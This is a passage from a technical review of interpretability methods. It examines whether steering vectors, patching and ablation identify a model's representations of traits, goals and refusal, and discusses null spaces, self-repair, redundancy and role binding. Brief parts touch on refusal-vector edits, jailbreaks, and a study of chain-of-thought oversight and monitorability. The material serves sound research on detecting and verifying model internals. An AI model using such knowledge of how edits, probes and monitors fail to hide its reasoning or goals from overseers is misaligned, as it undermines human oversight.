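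## Does a successful intervention identify the representation the model uses?

Even when an intervention's success doesn't depend on a dormant pathway or an inflated effect, it may not reveal which representation the model uses. If many different vectors make a model equally polite, the success of one is no reason to call it the model's representation of politeness. Evidence identifies a representation only if it rules out the alternatives. Successful steering rarely does this, although the most direct argument for that conclusion is weaker than it looks.

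### Adding what later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors steer a model in the same way. When the push is small, steering changes the model's output scores by approximately

Δo = αJv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the activation on each output score. If later layers ignore some vector n, then Jn = 0, and so J(v + n) = Jv. Adding any amount of n to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged. The vectors that J sends to zero make up its null space.

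In a toy case, an activation has three entries, and the two outputs depend only on the first two entries. The steering vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then have exactly the same effect on the outputs, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one a researcher had used.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means, as is done for most persona vectors, and applied it at a middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector and had classifiers score the replies to 100 new prompts. They measured the change in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random additions per trait, the average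 change was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted a second vector for each trait by taking the main direction of variation in the activations. Its cosine similarity with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, depending on the model and trait, yet the scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. They conclude that behavioural evidence alone cannot justify saying that a steering vector represents a concept.

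### Does the null space exist?

The toy case has a null space because it has fewer outputs than activation entries. A language model scores some 50,000 tokens from an activation with only about 2,000 to 8,000 entries, so its Jacobian may have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on the weaker claim that many directions have very small effects. But a large enough addition along such a direction would still change the output. The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are interchangeable only if the difference between them doesn't affect the output on any prompt.

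To estimate how many directions the models ignore, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, depending on the layer. But if they recorded one activation per prompt, the activations could vary around their average along at most 199 directions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked empty even if the model used them. Editing activations along a direction in which they don't normally vary may also have a large effect, as dormant pathways show. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether later layers ignore the directions they counted as empty.

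Another of their measurements suggests that later layers do respond to these directions. This time they added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. A vector in the null space would have left the output scores unchanged, but this one moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering had in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that the addition moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing a vector removes the old one and adds a new one, which changes the activation √2 times as much as the addition alone. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73, so they are not evidence of a null space.

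### What the equal scores show

The random vectors added in the main test had length one, which may be small compared with the length of the steering vector. If the steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by less than 6 degrees, so it would be unsurprising if the old and new vectors had similar steering effects.

We would also expect random vectors to have small effects if the model had exactly one direction for politeness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so adding it hardly changes the activation's component along that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with one representation of politeness from a model with many.

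The comparison between extraction methods has a different weakness, because equal scores mean little if neither vector changed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but their effect sizes compare one steered model with another, not with the unsteered model. The sentiment vectors in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so the second points partly in the opposite direction to the first. If the two were equally long and their effects added up, the rest of the second vector would have to raise sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly per unit of length as the first vector does for the two to have equal effects. More likely, neither had much effect. The main direction of variation also has no preferred sign, so the same calculation could have returned the opposite vector, which should have the opposite effect.

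The equivalence did not always hold either. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the random addition changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d) on the kind of prompts the vector came from. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores should usually make it smaller.

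### The part that later layers read

Even if a null space exists, the model does not necessarily have many representations of a trait. Any steering vector is the sum of a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and the vector's effect on the output determines the perpendicular part exactly. In the toy case, every vector equivalent to (1, 2, 0) begins with 1 and 2 and can differ only in the third entry, which has no effect on the output.

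For the same reason, low cosine similarity between steering vectors isn't evidence that the model uses several representations. Suppose later layers respond only to the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to one another, but each has a component of ½ along that direction, so all four steer the model equally well.

Different refusal vectors may act through largely the same connections in a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one computed as a difference of means and two trained by different methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between later components carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 per cent of the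 difference-of-means vector's effect, and the sets for the three vectors overlapped by about 90 per cent. The set found with one vector also worked well for the others, whereas random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10 per cent of the effect.

Some of this overlap may arise because all three vectors are added at the same layer and must produce the same kind of refusal. Comparing them with a vector for an unrelated behaviour, added at the same layer, would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal. But Cheng and colleagues also found that a small set of entries is important in all three vectors, as we would expect if later layers use a common part. Removing that part from each vector and steering with the remainder would test this explanation directly.

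Later layers might instead use several directions together, in which case the evidence may identify the subspace without identifying any single direction in it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) treats such a subspace as a block of coordinates. It proves that if each concept depends on one block, setting the whole block keeps the same meaning under any reversible change of coordinates within it. The guarantee does not cover changes that mix blocks.

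Two on-off switches show what can go wrong. They can be described by the state of each switch, or by whether they differ and the state of the second. Both descriptions contain the same information. Turning the first switch off is a simple change to one entry in the first description, but in the second description it requires copying the second entry into the first, so the change depends on another entry.

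For personas, the theorem supports claims about a subspace more than claims about the individual axes inside it. Nadaf's persona subspace has four directions for each subject, and its effects don't justify labeling one direction recklessness and another dishonesty. However, the theorem takes the division into blocks as given, and finding the right blocks in a language model is the harder problem. Zaghw and colleagues tested the theorem only in a small synthetic experiment.

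### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates activations to find a variable, but a rotation is only one kind of reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues discuss this theorem. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps.

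If each input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, assigning each activation whatever value the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. With such a map, even the thermostat that stores only a table would count as having a set point, because "set the target to 23°C" could be translated as "rewrite the lines for 20, 21 and 22". The owner could control the device perfectly this way, but the set point would exist only in her translation.

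Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks. One of their tasks was to complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable that records which person is the giver. The learned maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia language models that still had random weights. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, again with random weights, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent. The problem therefore extends to networks that the theorem doesn't cover, since a random network doesn't solve the task.

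Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest Pythia model's performance as it learned the task, while the most powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task.

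Restricting the search to linear maps also affects where researchers find a variable. In the network that compared pairs, the variables seemed much harder to control by the third layer when researchers used linear maps, but non-linear maps worked almost equally well in every layer. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear search may miss a variable that the network stores in another form, while an unrestricted search finds variables that the network doesn't have.

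### Why linear maps, and what they assume

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every implementation explains what the network does, so they ask for correct predictions on untried inputs. If a map relies on representational vehicles that aren't part of how the network works, we have little reason to expect it to handle a new input correctly.

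Sutter and colleagues' own results support this standard, because their learned map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price is in a given range when the currency is unfamiliar. The equivalent test for a persona direction would be whether it predicts in which new conversations the trait will appear. Position on the Assistant Axis does this to a modest degree for harmful replies.

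Linear storage is easy for later layers to read, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But most of the research they review searches only with linear maps, which would rarely reveal such a variable. Non-linear storage does occur in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. When trained to repeat sequences, these networks can use a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store where the symbol occurred. Searching only with linear maps is therefore a reasonable bet about how models store information, but a failed search doesn't show that a model lacks a goal.

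Geiger and colleagues also describe three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. The third condition fits beliefs well. When an agent in a maze heads for the wrong square, a state that records the target as being there helps explain the mistake. A goal doesn't describe how things are, so it is less clear what it would mean for a goal to be wrong. Evidence about goals therefore has to rely more on how the system uses the state.

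### From control to a causal variable

In *Position*, a paper on causality and generalisation, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to separate what an experiment shows from what researchers conclude, with refusal as their example.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer. | Whether this layer produces refusal |
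| Does changing them change refusal? | This edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| On this jailbroken prompt, would a different activation have led to refusal? | The edit would have changed this reply. | Whether it would change other replies |

Steering establishes that adding a vector changes the model's behaviour by an amount that depends on the vector's strength, so the vector can be used to control that behaviour. Saying that the model represents honesty along that vector is a further claim, that the vector corresponds to an internal variable through which the model normally produces honest replies. Joshi and colleagues list several ways this could be false even though steering works. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work as well, or the edit may change the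 behaviour through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

A researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice, with and without an edit, and compare the results, so the view that questions about individual replies are especially hard to answer seems too pessimistic for some cases. The difficulty is in choosing the edit. For example, "Would the model have lied if it had not wanted approval?" has no answer until someone specifies which change to the activations amounts to not wanting approval, and that is itself in dispute.

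The examples in a dataset also limit which representations researchers can identify. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if every flattering reply in a dataset is also warm, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a direction for flattery from a direction for warmth. They also need replies that have only one of the two traits.

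Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. The wording of 53.5 per cent of them could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Language models rated the claims, and their ratings agreed only moderately. The study also counted words such as "encodes" as strong claims, although many researchers use them loosely. The figure fell to 47 per cent when such conventions were treated more leniently. Both figures describe wording and don't measure how many of the findings are wrong.

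Joshi and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would support calling a steering direction a causal variable. The direction should keep its effect across different kinds of prompts, and the effect should be specific to a limited subspace. Ideally, edits to the direction should combine with edits to other parts of the model as a proposed algorithm predicts, which is the standard of causal abstraction. Because a single edit can succeed for many reasons, a set of edits that produces the predicted result in every combination rules out more alternative explanations.

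Such a test of a goal could use an agent in a maze with a piece of cheese and a key. The proposed algorithm has one variable for which object the agent seeks and another for where each object is. Changing the first variable should send the agent to the key instead of the cheese, and swapping the recorded positions should send it to the wrong square. Making both changes at once should make the agent look for the key where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues changed only the recorded position of the cheese, and Srivastava and Aqlan changed only the robot's task.

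## What do the tests miss when a representation is distributed?

Most of the tests so far edit one place in a model at a time. That works for the set-point thermostat, which keeps its target in one register, but a language model can spread a goal or persona over many layers, heads and token positions. When it does, different tests produce different kinds of misleading results.

| Case | In the model | Misleading result |
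|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Several sites hold the same goal. | Patching any one site changes nothing. |
| Compensation | Later components make up for what an ablation removes. | Ablating a part that the model uses does little damage. |
| Binding | The model stores a trait together with the character who has it. | A vector for the trait doesn't reveal whose trait it is. |
| Rebuilding | The representation forms only at certain tokens. | A probe finds the task everywhere, but patching works at few tokens. |

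### Three copies of a goal

Suppose an agent in a maze can seek either cheese or a key, and three sites in its network each store one of these as the goal. The sites could be three token positions that later tokens can attend to. The agent seeks the object stored at most of the sites. A researcher copies activations from a run where the agent seeks the key into a run where it seeks the cheese.

| Sites patched | Sites A, B and C then record | The agent seeks |
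|---|---|---|
| None | cheese, cheese, cheese | cheese |
| A | key, cheese, cheese | cheese |
| A and B | key, key, cheese | key |
| A, B and C | key, key, key | key |

Patching B or C alone also has no effect, and patching any other pair works as well as patching A and B. A probe would detect the goal at all three sites, so a researcher who probed and patched them one at a time might conclude that the model represents its goal without using it.

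*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) shows how to divide up a joint effect of this kind. The interaction between two sites is the effect of editing both, minus the effect of editing each alone. If a switch to the key counts as 1, patching any one site has an effect of 0 and patching any two has an effect of 1, so each pair has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The three pairs add up to 3, but patching all three sites has an effect of 1, so the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. The whole effect comes from interactions, which tests of single sites don't measure.

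The researcher can change the agent's goal by replacing the contents of two sites, but she has to erase all three to remove it if a blank site counts for neither object. After she erases two, the third still records the cheese, so the agent still seeks it.

Arghal and colleagues' patches at single layers never changed their maze agent's move. The model may have stored redundant copies of the goal, or stored it somewhere they didn't patch, so a failed patch at one site doesn't show that a goal is absent. Patches at every layer did change the move but, as with whole-layer patching, they would work even in a model with no separate goal, so their success doesn't show that the goal is isolable.

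Persona steering is less prone to this problem because researchers usually add the vector at every token, which changes the copies at different positions together.

### Later components that compensate

Redundant copies exist before anyone edits the model, whereas in compensation, or self-repair, later components change their output because of the edit. Researchers first noticed this in the backup heads of GPT-2 Small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then reported it across whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

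The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, it measured how much the layer's output directly raised the score of the likeliest next word, and how far that score fell when the output was replaced with one from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers lose information too, but in most layers it was smaller. When an attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lowered the word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes offset about 70 per cent of the loss.

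A toy model in the same paper shows why an ablation that does no damage is hard to interpret. The output is y = x + f, where x is the part that the researcher ablates and f is a later part. If f is always −x, the output is 0 with or without x, so x never affects it. If f is normally 0 but supplies x's usual value whenever x is missing, ablating x leaves the output unchanged even though x normally produces it.

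Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the research to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the right word's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

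Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal from normal (1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

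E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" and γ are fixed numbers for each component. A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 followed the line with a slope reliably different from zero, and the lines predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. γ was negative for 52 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. If own is 0 and γ is −2, the component lowers the preference by 2 in ordinary operation and has no effect once the signal is gone. Ablation then seems to trigger 2 points of compensation, when the component has only stopped lowering the preference.

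*Copy Suppression* (2023) had found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where two heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. It also found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth, so counterweights may be less common in other tasks and components.

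Their formula also allows for backups that look dormant. If own is 2 and γ is −2, a component contributes 0 normally and 2 after the ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers examine only its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

When researchers ablate a component, λ depends on whether they replace its activation with zero, an average or its value from another prompt. It also varies from prompt to prompt, so two studies of the same component could report different amounts of repair.

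Researchers can distinguish compensation from redundant copies by ablating a component while holding its suspected backups at their ordinary outputs. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three heads that normally supply "Mary" lowered the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held eight known backup heads at their ordinary outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so those heads had been compensating.

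Removing the preference vector from Gemma 3 27B changed almost none of the model's choices, which could be due to either redundancy or compensation. Freezing suspected backups in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whose trait is it?

A model that reads about a cruel doctor and a kind patient has to represent which of them is cruel. A plain sum of concept vectors can't do this, because adding "cruel", "kind", "doctor" and "patient" gives the same total when the doctor is kind and the patient is cruel.

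*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that models instead store pairs of a filler (the content) and a role (its place in a structure):

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a grid of numbers. Let cruel be (1, 0) and kind (0, 1), and let the roles be the Assistant, (1, 0), and the user, (0, 1). With one row per entry of the filler and one column per entry of the role, the two possible states are

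| State | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel Assistant, kind user | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Kind Assistant, cruel user | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Multiplying a grid by a role's vector recovers that role's filler. Multiplying by the Assistant's vector gives the first column, which is (1, 0), meaning cruel, in the first state and (0, 1), meaning kind, in the second.

A cruelty vector that ignores roles has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying it entry by entry with either state and adding the results gives 0, so it can't distinguish a cruel Assistant from a cruel user. A vector built only from the Assistant's replies has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and gives 1 for the first state and −1 for the second. It identifies the cruel Assistant but would miss a change in the user. Probes and difference-of-means vectors are both limited in this way, because what they measure depends on which characters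 had the trait in the examples. Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that the Assistant Axis describes the user at the user's tokens raises the same problem.

The evidence that models use this structure comes from simple sentences, not personas. The researchers fitted the formula to activations from sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and it explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in three language models. They then repeated a patching experiment in which the model had to name the sentence's subject. Instead of patching in the activation from a second run, they patched in one calculated by changing only the word in the subject role. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated patches correlated with those of the ordinary patches at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

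The match shows that the formula captures what the patch changes, but it isn't strong evidence for role-filler pairs in particular. The prompts differed only in their subject, so a model with a separate vector for each combination, such as "linguist as subject", would give the same result. In a more informative experiment, the fitted formula also worked for pairs of words and roles that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

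Binding can also change while the content stays the same. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B a prompt saying that the coffee was in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, then asked what Box Z contained. They found a direction that mainly encoded each box's place in the list. Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", and two steps made it answer "map", although some steps repeated or skipped an item. So this model seems to match boxes to contents partly by a marker for their order, which doesn't encode what the contents are. If models connect characters to traits in this way, an edit could transfer cruelty from one character to another without changing the reading of a probe for cruelty.

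### Representations that form only at certain tokens

A model may also represent a task in a usable form only shortly before it has to act. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers that demonstrated a task, such as finding opposites. They copied one token's activation into the same place in a prompt without examples and checked whether the model now performed the task.

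The colon just before the answer carried the task over to the new prompt. The other formatting tokens tested, such as "Q" and the line break, almost never did. Yet at all of these tokens, a linear probe could identify with near-perfect accuracy which of 14 tasks the model was doing. Differences in vocabulary explain part of this, but the probe's accuracy stayed high among tasks that used the same words.

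Patching a "Q" token would therefore suggest that the model had no representation of the task, while probing the same token would suggest that it did. The results fit better with two kinds of representation, one that persists and identifies the task and another that forms at the colon and makes the model carry it out. Li and colleagues found some overlap between the two.

Even patching the activation at the colon didn't always recover the whole task. In two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a list, the patch recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples, although the model had clearly learned from those examples. When a prompt demonstrated a different task for each word in a list, patching the colon carried over mainly the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between answers, but patching only the commas didn't fully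 restore those tasks either. Li and colleagues think the model spreads these tasks over both kinds of token.

These are operations on single words, so they are closer to function vectors than to goals. A goal that the model rebuilt before each action would cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, because editing it at one moment would change at most one action, much as patches before the first action token failed to redirect the robot. Li and colleagues also patched only one token and one layer at a time, so a method that edited several together might find usable representations at tokens where theirs did not.

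### Editing chosen sets of sites

Researchers can also patch several sites together without patching all of them. Ma and Rui did this with the five heads that carried a rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, none of which had a measurable effect alone. Choosing which heads to patch is hard because the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of heads. Five heads have 31 non-empty subsets, and Quirke tested all of them for each group of five. In some groups a single head accounted for most of the effect, such as one that Qwen2.5-7B needed for arithmetic, while in others all five contributed. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 3.8 trillion sets of eight.

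A faster search starts by patching every site, then removes sites one at a time as long as the effect remains. This takes about n tests for n sites and ends with a minimal set, from which no site can be removed without losing the effect. But this set may not be the smallest or the only one. In the maze example, the search ends with B and C if it removes site A first, but with A and B if it removes C first, so neither pair is the location of the goal.

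Gong and colleagues' method starts from a set S of components that researchers already know to be important. It scores every other component u by how much more its ablation matters once S is gone:

score(u) = (effect of ablating u with S removed) − (effect of ablating u with S intact)

Testing the 141 other heads in GPT-2 Small this way takes 284 runs of the model per batch of prompts. The method identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When the test started from three wrong heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. In tests on other mechanisms, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

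The method can still miss redundancy across three or more sites. If the researcher has already switched site A to the key, switching site B changes the agent's goal, so the search finds B. If she has instead erased A, erasing B still does nothing because site C remains. She would have to erase both A and B before erasing C had any effect.

Researchers can also erase a signal and measure how much of it returns later in the network. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, erased a signal at layer 8 and found that it had recovered to about 99 per cent of its original size by the last layer. Erasing it at layer 8 had almost no effect on the output, while erasing it at layers 20 and 25 had a lasting effect, probably because fewer layers were left to rebuild it. If a persona direction seems unnecessary when researchers ablate it at one early layer, it could have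 recovered in the same way. Nadaf's persona subspace also reappeared after an edit to the weights, though that edit may have missed its target.

Any search over many sets also needs a control for the search itself, since the best of thousands will look impressive by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure on data with the labels shuffled within each pair, then tests whether the real set of heads does better than the sets found that way. A set that passes has an effect beyond chance, but it may be neither minimal nor unique, and the size of its effect can depend on how the researchers ablate it.

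### How often do localisation claims survive?

There is no good estimate of how often claims to have located a representation hold up under stricter tests. The broadest audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), examined what ten papers on the internals of models reported, but didn't try to replicate their results. None of the papers had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, such as that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Three partially tested whether such an assumption was false, and none did so fully. Lin and Liu didn't choose the papers at random. They found no section on assumptions in a second audit of 30 papers either, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

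Two studies that ran stricter tests had largely negative results. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) looked for a site where an edit would reliably change how much a cue in the prompt influenced the model's answer. Of seven patching tests, only the initial scan found a larger effect in cases where the cue had changed the answer than in matched controls. That difference disappeared when the researchers patched the selected sites and when they used new examples. They acknowledge that their methods may have been too limited to find the mechanism.

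Quirke's heads came closer to passing. For 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, Quirke found a group of five heads whose removal mainly damaged that task. Quirke also reports eight cases, some single heads and some whole groups, in which the task was readable from the activations and restoring activity on the same prompt repaired at least 82 per cent of the damage. None of the eight specifically transferred the operation to another prompt, so they meet the criteria of location and necessity but not transfer.

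A model may have a transferable representation even if a transfer test fails. Quirke checked the method with a function vector known to work. The vector raised success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The heads' activations may likewise have carried an operation that couldn't override the new prompt's instructions.

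Whether a test finds a compact representation can even depend on the random seed used in training. Quirke trained three small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and all three learned to add and subtract perfectly. Only one of them stored the choice between adding and subtracting in a compact form at one token. Editing it at that token switched the operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control.
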